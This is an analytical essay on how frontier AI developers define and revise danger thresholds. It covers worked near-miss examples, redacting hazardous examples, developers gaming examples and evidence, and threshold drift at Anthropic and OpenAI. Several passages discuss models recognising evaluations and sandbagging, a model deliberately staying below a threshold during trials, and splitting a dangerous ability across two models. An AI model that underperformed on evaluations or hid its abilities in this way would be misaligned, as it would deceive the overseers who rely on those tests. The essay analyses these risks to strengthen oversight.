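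No published case changes one element of the first condition and keeps the rest. A drafter would have to invent some, starting from Astra's results and making a single change each time. In all three of these, the model also fails the second condition:

| Change to Astra's facts | Verdict | Annotation |
|---|---|---|
| The exploits work, but none is of critical severity | Does not cross | The model must manage the most severe kind. A larger number of lesser exploits does not compensate |
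| The model breaks the browser and fails on nine other hardened systems | Does not cross | One system is not "many", however widely people use it |
| An expert reads the model's notes each day and tells it which leads to drop | Does not cross | The expert supplies judgement that the model lacks. Restarting a crashed computer would not count as intervention |

The last annotation draws on Sol's record. Sol was bad at choosing between leads, so a person who does this for a model makes an essential contribution, unlike someone who restarts a computer. If the annotation were only "daily contact is too much," evaluators would not know the reason for the limit and could not apply it to an expert who wrote only once but told the model exactly where to look.

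The browser example needs more work, because the second condition lacks the word "many". A model that, given only a general goal, could carry out a whole attack on one or two hardened targets might be Critical even if it failed on nine other systems. To keep the example a near miss, the drafters would have to add that the model can build the browser exploit but cannot use it to complete an attack. They might then notice that the second condition makes "many" matter much less than it seems to, and decide whether they intended that.

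OpenAI might also disagree with some of these verdicts. It could decide that a model that needs brief daily advice from an expert is dangerous enough to be Critical, and that would be a reason to write the example before such a model exists.

Reasoning from earlier cases would not be a big change for the company. It ruled out the Critical level for two smaller GPT-5.6 models because they were less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. In September it placed GPT-6 Sol, a separate model, below Critical after finding that it performed much like GPT-5.6 Sol, and noted that the smaller GPT-6 Luna did worse. The July finding on GPT-5.6 Sol therefore supports the verdicts on four other models. If that finding was wrong, those verdicts may be wrong too, so its deciding element is worth recording properly.

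### A near miss made of numbers

When a threshold concerns a rate, drafters can calculate a near miss. One test in Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling in the rate of AI progress. Drafters can express progress as an effective scaleup, the factor by which a developer would have had to multiply its computing power to get the same improvement without better methods.

Suppose the ordinary pace is a ninefold scaleup each year. Two ordinary years then give a scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81, so a company that doubles its rate of progress achieves an 81-fold scaleup in one year. In general, an *x*-fold scaleup in one year equals log *x* / log 9 years of ordinary progress.

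| Scaleup in one year | Ordinary years of progress | Doubles the rate? |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 1.0 | No |
| 18-fold | 1.3 | No |
| 27-fold | 1.5 | No (near miss) |
| 81-fold | 2.0 | Yes |

The 27-fold case is useful because it exposes a natural mistake. Someone who reads "double the rate" as "double the ninefold" will put the line at 18 and wrongly conclude that 27 crosses it. Examples at 12-fold or 90-fold would not reveal the error, because both readings put 12 below the line and 90 above it.

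Whether the 27-fold year crosses the threshold also depends on the baseline. If the ordinary pace were fivefold a year, doubling it would require only a 25-fold scaleup, and the 27-fold year would cross the threshold. Estimates of past progress are rough enough for this to matter, so the example has to include the ninefold baseline and the period it comes from.

An 81-fold year is still not sufficient by itself, because automation must also be a plausible cause. A second near miss could describe an 81-fold year caused by an enormous purchase of chips, with researchers working as they did before. The annotation would read, "The rate has doubled, but automation is not the cause."

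### When an example is dangerous to publish

Neither of those near misses would help anyone do harm, but an accurate one about biological weapons might. Suppose the cookery school wanted to keep its soufflé method secret. It could safely announce that one assistant enables beginners to make the dish and another does not. But if it added that the second assistant explains everything except when to open the oven, every reader would learn which step matters. Readers learn from a near miss because it isolates one feature, so if that feature is a technical step, someone who wants to make a weapon can learn it too.

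In cybersecurity the problem is partly temporary. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra broke, their configurations and how the exploits worked, because some systems might remain unpatched. It could add more detail to the example once the makers have fixed the flaws and users have installed the updates. Human biology can't be patched like software, so dangerous biological details may stay dangerous indefinitely.

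OpenAI already has material that resembles biological examples. It developed three scenarios for the High level, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and was preparing four more for Critical. The company does not publish the details because they may enable harm, but it showed the High scenarios to selected outside reviewers.

The simplest remedy is to report only how the assisted and unassisted groups performed, and to call the task "a difficult laboratory procedure". Outsiders could then check the arithmetic but not whether the task was difficult. Suppose 16 of 20 novices succeeded with the model and 4 without it. That gap would mean much less if weapon-makers rarely found the procedure hard.

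A drafter can also use a harmless substitute. One of OpenAI's tests for the Critical biological level asks a model to predict how small changes affect a well-studied human protein. OpenAI provisionally set the mark at 0.60, and Astra scored 0.40. Another test uses viruses that infect only bacteria. Examples built on such tests can be published in quite precise form, and other laboratories could repeat the tests if they had the data. But these tests measure the dangerous capability only indirectly. OpenAI acknowledges that they are proxies and that setting a mark for them is difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

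Redaction keeps the real case but removes the hazardous facts. The public might see the verdict, the test conditions and a deciding element such as "could not complete one laboratory stage", with the stage blacked out. OpenAI's framework allows it to redact published results to protect safety or intellectual property. A reader could not tell which reason applied, or whether the missing stage was a real obstacle or a minor inconvenience.

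Redaction should leave test conditions in wherever possible, because they reveal little and can determine the result. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, well below OpenAI's mark of 80%. It had refused many of the others. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes, to avoid underestimating what the model knew, the score rose to 90%. An example that gave either score without the scoring method would mislead evaluators about whether the model had reached the mark.

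A fully confidential example can keep all its detail, and expert reviewers can check it against their own knowledge. OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders to refine its understanding of the Critical biological threats, so developers can find qualified reviewers. But the developer usually chooses those reviewers, and a watchdog that disputes a determination cannot cite an example it has never seen. The developer could publish a digital fingerprint of each confidential example, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. Outsiders could later confirm that the wording had not changed, but not that the example was sensible.

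A developer could also use a secret near miss to clear a model, and nobody outside could check the model's resemblance to it. A status clause could prevent this by letting confidential examples extend a threshold but never narrow it, much as the law in Victoria does for published examples.

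## Are examples easier to game than criteria?

A developer could also abuse examples other than secret near misses. It could build or describe a model so that it falls just outside a published positive example, or its assessors could cite whichever past case best supports release. Both would be deliberate, whereas the accountants Clor-Proell and Nelson studied leaned towards an example without any such motive. A model could also recognise a published case as a test and behave differently during it.

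People game both criteria and examples, so the question is which method leaves more room for abuse and which makes abuse easier to catch. The best evidence comes from tax and accounting, where advisers have worked around definitions for decades with a lot of money at stake.

### Designing around a line

Under a 1976 American accounting standard, a company had to record a lease on its balance sheet as an asset and a debt if the lease met any of four tests. Two of the tests were whether the lease lasted at least 75% of the asset's useful life and whether the present value of the payments was at least 90% of the asset's value. For a machine worth $1 million, a lease with payments of $900,000 in present value had to go on the balance sheet, but one with payments of $899,000 could stay off if it also avoided the other tests. Companies wrote leases to fall just below the thresholds, so two firms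 with almost the same obligations could report very different debts.

Fulcrum Inquiry (2003), a consultancy, noted that detailed accounting rules often included such lines, as safe harbours and mathematical tests, and that auditors generally welcomed them. From 2019, listed companies adopted a replacement lease standard that uses phrases such as "major part" and "substantially all", though its guidance still offers 75% and 90% as one reasonable way to apply them. The incentive to design around the line fell mainly because companies now record nearly all leases of more than a year on the balance sheet, so keeping a lease under 90% gains them much less.

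Whether precision encourages this behaviour can depend on incentives. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* reports that people preparing accounts inflated income more under precise standards than under loose ones when their incentives were short-term, and less when their incentives were long-term. A developer with a finished model and a release date is probably closer to the short-term case.

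An example is harder to game than a percentage. The cookery school's two trials show that a gap of 12 beginners crosses the threshold and a gap of 1 does not. A manufacturer that engineers a gap of 11 avoids matching the first example but can't be sure that its assistant is below the threshold. The near miss, a gap of 1, is a more tempting target because the school has already accepted that result. The manufacturer could enter a version that withholds one recipe, get a gap of 1, and restore the recipe after the trial.

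A developer can deliberately keep a model below a threshold without gaming it. If the developer removes dangerous knowledge from the model and the knowledge stays out, the threshold has served its purpose. Splitting the ability between two models would be gaming, for example if one finds software flaws and the other turns any flaw it receives into a working attack. Each model might resemble a published near miss, but a customer with access to both would have the full ability the threshold was meant to catch.

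### A purpose test with examples on both sides

US tax officials have had a rule against this sort of design since 1995. Section 1.701-2 of the Treasury regulations applies to partnerships, which American law lets people arrange very flexibly. *Anti-abuse rule* (2004), as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the tax authority recast a transaction if a principal purpose was to cut the partners' tax substantially in a way that is inconsistent with the intent of partnership tax law, even if the transaction fits "the literal words" of another provision.

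Eleven examples follow, each with facts and an analysis. Eight describe acceptable transactions and three describe abusive ones. Two of the examples involve "basis", the amount that tax law treats as an owner's cost. A higher basis means a larger deduction or loss. In both, a partner with a basis of $100 leaves the partnership and takes two assets. The law divides the $100 between the assets in proportion to the partnership's own basis in each, regardless of what they are worth.

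| | Acceptable | Abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Who leaves | A partner in an established business, for business reasons | A buyer who joined in order to acquire the partnership's land |
| Assets taken | One worth $60, and equipment worth $40 | Land worth $95, and a minor asset worth $5 |
| Partnership's basis in them | $40 and $40 | $5 and $5 |
| Leaver's basis in them | $50 and $50 | $50 and $50 |
| Tax advantage | An extra $10 to deduct quickly on the equipment | A $45 loss as soon as the buyer sells the minor asset |

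In both cases, the partners chose the assets for their tax effect. The analysis allows the established partner's advantage because Congress knowingly tolerated some distortion to give genuine businesses a simple rule. It rejects the buyer's advantage because the minor asset was economically trivial and served to produce the loss.

These annotations are useful, but the two cases are not a true near miss because they differ in who left, why they left, how much the second asset mattered and how large the advantage was. An established partner who left for business reasons but took a trivial asset would fall between them.

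The regulation says that its examples "do not delineate the boundaries" of permissible or impermissible transactions, and that adding or removing any fact may change the outcome. An adviser therefore can't copy an approved example, alter one detail and be sure of the result. Honest taxpayers can't be sure either, which may be why the New York State Bar Association's *Tax Section Report 797* recommended adding examples to the proposed rule. According to Tax Analysts' *IRS Finalizes Partnership Allocation Antiabuse Rules for Contributed Property*, the authority declined requests for examples of abusive transactions when it finalised a related rule in 2010.

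One recent case shows that a purpose test can be effective but slow. In December 2002 an investor, John Howard, paid $300,164 for most of a partnership called Pimlico. A second partnership, which Pimlico almost wholly owned, held unpaid invoices owed by a bankrupt Brazilian builder. It claimed a tax basis of $23,075,495 in the invoices, sold them for $357,144 and reported the difference, $22,718,351, as a loss. Howard's share was about $20.4 million. The law at the time let the buyer of a partner's interest take over the loss built into property that the partner had contributed. Congress closed that loophole in 2004.

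The US Tax Court disallowed the loss in 2024, in an opinion that Pimlico, LLC's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) reprints. It held that the arrangement was a disguised sale of the invoices and also violated the anti-abuse rule. If Howard had bought the invoices directly, his basis would have been roughly what he paid. One factor in the regulation is what the tax would have been if supposedly separate steps had been a single transaction, and the court used it to look through the chain of partnerships. A framework could take the same approach to the developer with two half-dangerous models by requiring assessors to judge the models together.

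The appeals court upheld the result in 2025 but relied only on the disguised sale. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 30 March 2026 (Bloomberg Tax, *Supreme Court Passes on $22.7 Million Distressed Debt Sale Case*, 2026), more than 23 years after the transaction. In its petition, Pimlico had called the rule "completely unpredictable" and argued that no court had ever upheld its validity. That is a losing taxpayer's argument, but the appeals court did leave the question open.

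### Favourable cases and favourable advisers

A rule with eight approved examples gives an adviser eight chances to find a resemblance. A framework that had accumulated past determinations would give an assessor the same kind of chances. Suppose a developer's new model builds working attacks as well as an earlier model that crossed the threshold but, like another earlier model that stayed below it, loses track of long tasks. An assessor who wants to release the new model could write a truthful report that compares it only with the model that stayed below the threshold.

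Outside opinions do not always prevent this. Before claiming his loss, Howard obtained supportive opinion letters from the accounting firm BDO and a law firm. The Tax Court found that BDO had marketed the transaction to him, and its $865,000 consulting agreement with him also covered the letter. The law firm charged $100,000 to review the tax consequences.

Such opinions can protect taxpayers even when their claim fails. In a larger case, *Otay Project*, the Tax Court disallowed more than $713 million in deductions in February 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *No $713 Million Deduction in Partnership Basis-Shifting Transaction* (2026). It imposed no penalties, because three separate firms had written detailed opinions in the taxpayers' favour and the taxpayers had relied on them in good faith. Advisers can honestly believe the opinions they write. The danger for a framework is that a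 developer chooses which reviewers to ask, and a report that cites three supportive reviewers does not show whether the developer also consulted a fourth who disagreed.

### What happens when the wording gets stricter

Experiments with accountants suggest that making definitions more general would not fix the problem in these cases. Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, studied experienced auditors who had an incentive to let a client report aggressively. The auditors did so and justified it by how they interpreted the accounting standards.

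The year before, Hackenbrack and Nelson had worked with Andrew Cuccia to test whether stricter wording would stop this. In two tax experiments, practitioners worked under either a vague verbal threshold for disclosing a doubtful position or a more stringent numerical one. Those with the verbal threshold used its vagueness to support aggressive decisions. Those with the numerical threshold could not do that, so they interpreted the evidence more generously and made equally aggressive decisions.

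A threshold in the Code of Federal Regulations shows how this can happen. *Title 26 CFR 1.6694-2* defines a "realistic possibility" of success as "approximately a one in three, or greater, likelihood". An adviser might first estimate that a client's position has a 25% chance of success. The adviser could simply call 25% realistic if the standard were verbal, but can also meet the numerical standard by rereading the past cases, finding them a little more helpful than before, and raising the estimate to 35%.

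The experiments tested a number rather than an example, but an annotated threshold probably carries the same risk. Once an example has established how large a gap between novices is enough, a developer that wants to clear its model can dispute the trial instead. It might discard a group that had unusually good laboratory training, or treat refusals as failures. Whether Astra reached the mark on its laboratory questions depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. OpenAI chose the cautious method, but the mark did not require it.

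Criteria give developers this same latitude over evidence, and also let them choose how to interpret words and what to compare a model against. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects developers' thresholds for cyberattacks. Amazon asked about "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. One of Meta's scenarios involved attacks at "significantly less" than the black-market price. Magic, which builds coding models, used a number and asked whether the model cut an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws at least tenfold.

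Whether a model crosses even Magic's numerical threshold depends on what it is compared with. Suppose finding a flaw costs an expert $100,000 with no AI, $60,000 with last year's public models and $9,000 with the new one. The new model cuts the cost by a factor of about 11 compared with no AI, which crosses the threshold, but by a factor of less than 7 compared with last year's models, which does not. The threshold as quoted doesn't specify which comparison to use. An example that stated the starting cost would specify it.

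### Which abuse can an outsider see?

Outsiders can catch a departure from a published precedent more easily than a generous reading of "significant". If the cookery school clears an assistant after a trial of 17 against 4, a parent can point to the example of 16 against 4 and ask what was different. The school must then name a difference, and the parent can check whether the example's annotation treats it as relevant. If the rule contained only the word "significantly", the parent could disagree with the school but could not show that it had broken its own rule.

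*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that vague commitments make it difficult to tell whether an AI company has kept them. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a specific breach in February because its framework contained a requirement definite enough to compare with the company's actions.

This advantage depends on what the developer publishes. A parent who sees only the school's verdict cannot compare the result with the example. Even from a published result of 12 against 8, a parent could not tell that the school had run five trials and reported the mildest. The tax experiments suggest that precise examples might shift gaming from the wording to the evidence, which outsiders see least. Developers that adopt examples therefore need to report results in the same terms as the examples and list every trial they ran.

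### When the model has read the example

Much of the text that models learn from comes from the internet, so a published case may well end up in the training data of the models it is used to judge. If the case contains a test question, a model may score well by recalling the answer, which is why OpenAI rebuilt a cyber benchmark for Astra. A model that recognises the test could also perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Because recall raises scores and sandbagging lowers them, evaluators cannot correct a score by subtracting a fixed amount.

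Models sometimes express suspicion that they are being tested. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it does not prove that the model behaved differently.

Threshold examples can still be published, because they show which results count and are separate from the tasks used to measure ability. The school can publish "16 of 20 with the assistant, 4 of 20 without it" to everyone, including the assistant's manufacturer, because knowing the figures doesn't help a beginner cook. But it should keep the trial's menu secret. If the manufacturer knew the three dishes, it could train the assistant on those alone, and the trial would no longer show whether the assistant helped with any others.

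A model trying to stay below a threshold could use the published figures as a target, but it could use a clear criterion in much the same way. Either way, it would have to recognise the trial and control its effect on the people taking part. Printing a real test task inside an example would be a more serious mistake. If drafters want that much detail, they should use a task that evaluators have already retired.

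### Which remedies work against which abuse?

A purpose clause works best against a model that someone has designed around an example. It could provide that resembling a near miss does not clear a model if the developer changed the model, the test or the description to create that resemblance and the danger remains. Intentions are hard to prove, so the clause might work better if it depended only on whether the danger remains. The clause also gives a reviewer grounds to reject a selective comparison, but it has no effect on a model that detects when it is being tested.

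Such a clause also needs someone to enforce it. The tax authority could challenge Howard's partnership before an independent court, whereas a developer would usually interpret its own purpose clause. "The danger remains" is itself a general criterion, so it leaves as much room for interpretation as any other.

A statement that the examples are not exhaustive stops a developer from arguing that a model is safe merely because it resembles none of the positive ones. It does little to stop the developer from arguing that a model is safe because it matches a near miss. The American tax regulation addresses this by stating that its approved examples don't mark a boundary either, which leaves honest readers less certain. A framework could counter selective comparison by requiring assessors to discuss the closest example on each side of the line and explain why the model belongs with one of them.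 Anyone with the list could then spot an omission.

Held-back cases are most useful against recognition. Evaluators can write fresh tasks of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones, keep them out of public text and replace them after use. The model then can't recall the answers, though it may still notice that an artificial setting looks like a test. Held-back cases can also check the assessors. An outside body could record its own verdict on an invented case, slip the case into the assessors' work, and see whether they are more lenient when a release depends on the answer. But a developer that writes and keeps its own held-back cases can still design around them.

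Only outside reviewers can catch a developer gaming the evidence, and only if they see raw results and can run their own tests. They can also ask why a developer split an ability between two models or dropped an inconvenient trial. Howard's advisers show why it matters how reviewers are appointed. Someone other than the developer should choose them, their fee should not depend on the verdict, and the developer should have to disclose every opinion it requested. Companies still need to improve even their internal checks, since seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit.

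## Do examples keep a threshold from drifting?

A threshold can also move without anyone trying to get round it. The developer may rewrite the text, the people who apply it may become stricter or more lenient, or the real-world baseline for judging a model may change. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, so outsiders can follow changes in the wording, but there is no similar record of changes in how assessors interpret "significantly".

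A revision loosens a threshold if a model must do more to cross it, or if the developer must do less once the model has crossed it. It tightens the threshold if the reverse is true, and clarifies the threshold if it only rules out a reading that the drafters never intended. Many revisions do more than one of these.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

| Date and version | What the threshold covers | Effect |
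|---|---|---|
| September 2023 (1.0) | Nothing specific to AI research | |
| October 2024 (2.0) | Systems that can "significantly advance AI development" | Tightened |
| March 2025 (2.1) | Two levels: automating an entry-level researcher's work, and "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | Clarified |
| February 2026 (3.0) | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Loosened |
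| April 2026 (3.1) | The same doubling, but explicitly of AI capabilities and not of researchers' productivity | Clarified |
| July 2026 (3.4) | The same, but steady or slowing progress does not count | Clarified, and narrower than one earlier reading |

The first policy did have a threshold for autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. A model that reached this threshold came under stricter protections automatically. In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic added another threshold and loosened this one to a checkpoint that only prompted more testing and preparation. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned about the threats, and that it no longer thought the ability required stricter protections.

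A threshold can also weaken while its wording stays the same, if the safeguards it triggers are relaxed. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job would have triggered that standard, so reaching that threshold now required slightly less security. Anthropic's reason was that the danger from such a model came mainly from sabotage inside the company, not theft of the model's weights.

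The February 2026 rewrite went furthest. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that confidently ruling out the entry-level researcher threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective assessments than the company would like. The rewrite removed that threshold. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic replaced it with the test it had previously used for the higher of the two levels, and no longer promised the written safety case that the lower level had required. Anthropic did add a separate threshold for sabotage and committed to publishing regular risk reports. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably, because they preferred honesty about constraints to promises the company would not keep.

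The April clarification was a small change, but it removed the reading of the threshold that would have triggered safeguards soonest. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, so a company would probably reach a threshold based on productivity first. In November 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees, mostly heavy users of Claude. Their median estimate was that Opus 4.5 had doubled their own productivity, though the staff as a whole may have gained much less. On the productivity reading, the company might therefore have been fairly close to its new threshold when it published the text. Anthropic was probably right to call the change a clarification, because the original wording referred to "AI progress".

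Even after these revisions, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both can be true, because the announcement was about the direction of the company's research and the earlier conclusion was about a single model.

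METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). A worked example of a company that merely *expects* to double its rate of progress, with the evidence that would justify the expectation, would have given Anthropic, METR and Cotra the same case to compare with Anthropic's.

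Before the November announcement, the blogger thezvi predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the event. The announcement counts against this prediction, but the February rewrite fits it rather well.

### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, a beta version from December 2023, tracked the dangers of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It graded each as Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place. Version 2, from April 2025, kept only High and Critical, because the lower levels had played no part in the company's operations. Dropping them removed no safeguards, but the public could no longer see a model move from Low to Medium.

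OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion in Version 2. The old levels had used comparisons that were easy to picture, such as an ordinary news article for Medium and a successful national politician for High. In August 2024, OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Medium by a narrow margin. The change loosened the framework, since a model as persuasive as that politician would no longer trigger anything. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and said it would rely on its usage rules and on investigations of misuse. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Fortune that he thought the change was a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming.

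The weapons thresholds moved as well. In 2023, a model could be High by enabling an expert "to develop a novel threat vector". In 2025, High covers only novices and known threats, and Critical covers an expert's novel threat only if it is "highly dangerous". A model that helps an expert devise a new but moderately dangerous agent was therefore High under the first version, but that ability alone makes it neither High nor Critical under the second. If OpenAI had published such a model as an example of High, it would have had to keep that rating or announce that it had changed it.

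A list of changes can be incomplete. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the company's new text dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of most models (versions with extra training for a particular purpose), and that its list of changes didn't mention this.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its thresholds. It has explained why GPT-6 Astra was Critical and GPT-5.6 Sol was not, so readers will be able to check whether the new wording is looser or tighter by applying it to the same two models and seeing whether the verdicts change.

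### From fixed levels to argued cases

Both companies have also begun to rely more on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that each model was far enough below its thresholds. In February 2026, it stopped defining levels of protection for future models. It now considers fixed lists of controls for them "overly rigid" and recommends strong arguments for safety instead. OpenAI's September proposal would require a safety case before some training runs continue.

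This weakens one motive for drift, because a company gains less by classifying a model as just below a threshold if it must defend the model's safety either way. But assessors then have to decide what makes a safety argument strong, and their standard can drift too.

Examples of arguments, rather than of models, could help here. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk from automated research was very low, and accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. If Anthropic kept that argument on file with METR's reasons, later reviewers could see how much evidence an earlier reviewer had considered too little.

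### When assessors change and the text does not

In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some participants this share later fell to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Warning them about the effect did not prevent it, and neither did instructing and paying them to stay consistent. The same thing happened with 800 faces when threatening ones became rare, and with 240 research proposals when unethical ones became rare.

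When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, people became less willing to call a borderline dot blue. This is closer to the situation with AI. An assessor in 2023 might have been struck by a model that could troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. An assessor who now sees the same ability in every new model may consider it ordinary and reserve "significant help" for something stronger, even though the ability would help a novice as much as before.

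The comparison has limits. Levari and colleagues tested the rising case only with dots, and their participants judged one every few seconds, while a developer's assessors make a few determinations a year and can reread the old ones. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that when people learned after each answer whether they were right, they became *less* willing to call borderline dots blue as blue became rare. Assessors seldom get such feedback, because a wrong determination may never be discovered. A sample dot to refer to might have steadied participants' judgement, and a dated example could do the same for assessors, but these experiments did not test that.

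Some changes of judgement are improvements. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs with a tool that helped them turn their criteria into automatic checks. The practitioners needed criteria to start grading, but they revised those criteria as they graded. Some wanted to add new ones after seeing unexpected kinds of failure, and some reinterpreted existing ones to fit what the model tended to produce. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" and concluded that people cannot settle all their criteria before seeing any outputs.

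Adding a criterion to cover an unforeseen failure is a form of learning. Anthropic's July ruling on steady progress came about in a similar way, from a case that someone raised in discussion. Reinterpreting a criterion to suit the model is more worrying for a safety threshold, because the model is what's being assessed. An outsider who sees only the latest verdict can't tell which of these has happened, but has a fair chance of working it out if the old case, its verdict and the reason for changing that verdict are all on record.

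### A baseline that moves

Uplift is a comparison, so a threshold can drift even when its text and assessors stay the same. The cookery school, for example, might buy a slightly better assistant every year. Four in 20 beginners succeed with a cookbook and a search engine.

| Year | Successes with the assistant | Gap over the cookbook | Gap over the previous year's best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 20 | 3 | 3 |
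| 2 | 10 of 20 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 13 of 20 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 of 20 | 12 | 3 |

By the fourth year, the assistant has the same result as the school's positive example, so a teacher must be present. If the comparison group uses last year's assistant instead, the gap never exceeds 3 and the school never needs a teacher. If *s*ₜ is the number of successes in year *t*, the yearly gaps add up to the whole change:

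(*s*₁ − *s*₀) + (*s*₂ − *s*₁) + … + (*s*ₙ − *s*ₙ₋₁) = *s*ₙ − *s*₀

A developer that looks at one gap at a time can approve every step and never consider the total.

There is a reasonable case for using the moving comparison to decide whether to release a model, since withholding it may achieve little if an attacker can already use a rival's equally capable one. But the rival's model doesn't make the capability less dangerous, and several developers could each use the others' models to excuse their own. Anthropic partly separates the danger of a capability from the decision to release it. In its policy, it promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even if its own contribution is small. Its board and a separate oversight trust must also approve a risk report if a comparison with other models is a major part of the decision to proceed.

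Its threshold for novel weapons goes further, because a footnote sets the best AI models of 2023 as the comparison. A model released in 2028 would then be judged on all the help that AI had added since 2023, not only on its improvement over the models of 2027.

Version 3.0 had no such footnote. Anthropic rewrote this threshold in May 2026, making it easier to meet in one way and harder in another. The weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19, rather than far greater harm. But the model must now substitute for scarce experts, where previously it only had to "significantly help". thezvi thought this was a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only one route to a weapon.

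A fixed baseline year becomes hard to test against. By 2028, nobody could run a proper 2023 comparison group, because developers may have withdrawn that year's models, search engines will work differently, and volunteers can't forget what they have learned from newer AI. A dated example that recorded how such a group performed in 2023 would preserve some of the baseline, though the comparison would still be rough because the volunteers would differ.

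Anthropic's research threshold has the same difficulty in defining normal progress. Version 3.0 used progress from 2018 to 2024 as the baseline. The current version uses both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. If effective scaleup averaged ninefold a year and reached twelvefold a year in the fastest stretch, the scaleup needed to double the rate would rise from 81-fold to 144-fold a year.

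The illustrative figures have moved the other way. An appendix to Anthropic's 2025 policy put progress in 2018–2024 at about 35-fold a year, so doubling the rate meant roughly a thousandfold scaleup in one year. The current footnote uses 9-fold for a normal year and 81-fold for a year at double the rate. Anthropic offers the newer figures only as an example, but a reader who remembered only the phrase "two years in one" would miss that the figure for the doubled rate has fallen by more than a factor of ten.

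A threshold set by a test score can also drift if the test's tasks change. thezvi describes CoBench, which measures how many of Anthropic's past research problems a model can diagnose. It leaves out tasks that an earlier model already did reliably. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff, and its best internal model scored 62.8%. If the company dropped the tasks that this model does reliably and kept the 85% mark, the next model would have to be more capable to reach it.

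### Old cases and chains of small steps

An example can stop being useful as models improve, even if it was correct. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could rule out both research thresholds if a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This was a clear and convenient example while models failed such tasks, but once they succeed, it no longer helps locate the thresholds. The current policy has a single, much higher research threshold, and Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

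A growing collection of cases can even cause drift. The school's near miss has a gap of 1. A teacher might clear an assistant with a gap of 3 because 3 is close to 1, then use that decision to clear one with a gap of 5, and continue in steps of 2 up to 13. Each comparison looks fair, but the last assistant cleared does better than the published positive example.

A threshold can drift when assessors clear a model because it is only slightly more capable than one already cleared. OpenAI's reasoning about the smaller GPT-5.6 models does not have this problem, because they were less capable than the model it had cleared. To prevent drift, assessors can compare every new model with the original examples and not let later determinations change the threshold.

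Anthropic's 2025 policy handled a related problem well. It called for comprehensive testing when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model tested that way. If each new model doubles effective compute, comparing it only with the previous release would never trigger the tests. Anthropic's rule triggers them at the second release after the last tested model.

### Keeping the cases in order

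Each example should be dated, name the version of the framework it belongs to, and describe what its comparison group could use. When drafters overrule an example, they should leave it visible and say why. Reasons such as "the software it describes is no longer hardened", "we misread the trial" and "we now accept more risk" would all reverse a verdict, but only the last is a change in how much danger the company tolerates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already has a section on changes to the thresholds since the previous report, where these reasons would fit naturally.

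thezvi accepts that developers must sometimes relax a rule, because they would not dare to write strict rules if they could never loosen them. But he wants a much higher bar for relaxing a rule while a decision is pending. A framework could apply stricter examples immediately and more lenient ones only to models whose assessment has not begun.

A developer could detect a change in judgement by having its assessors re-rate old cases every year without knowing the original verdicts. Someone would need to remove the dates and model names, and alter details that identify a well-known model. Each batch should contain the same mixture of easy and difficult cases, because the experiments with dots suggest that the mixture affects where people draw the line.

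Suppose assessors re-rate 20 cases and reverse seven verdicts. If four reversals are stricter and three more lenient, the assessors are probably just inconsistent, but if six of the seven are more lenient, the threshold may have drifted. If each direction were equally likely, at least six of the seven would be more lenient about 6% of the time (8 of 128 possible outcomes), so the result would justify a closer look without proving drift.

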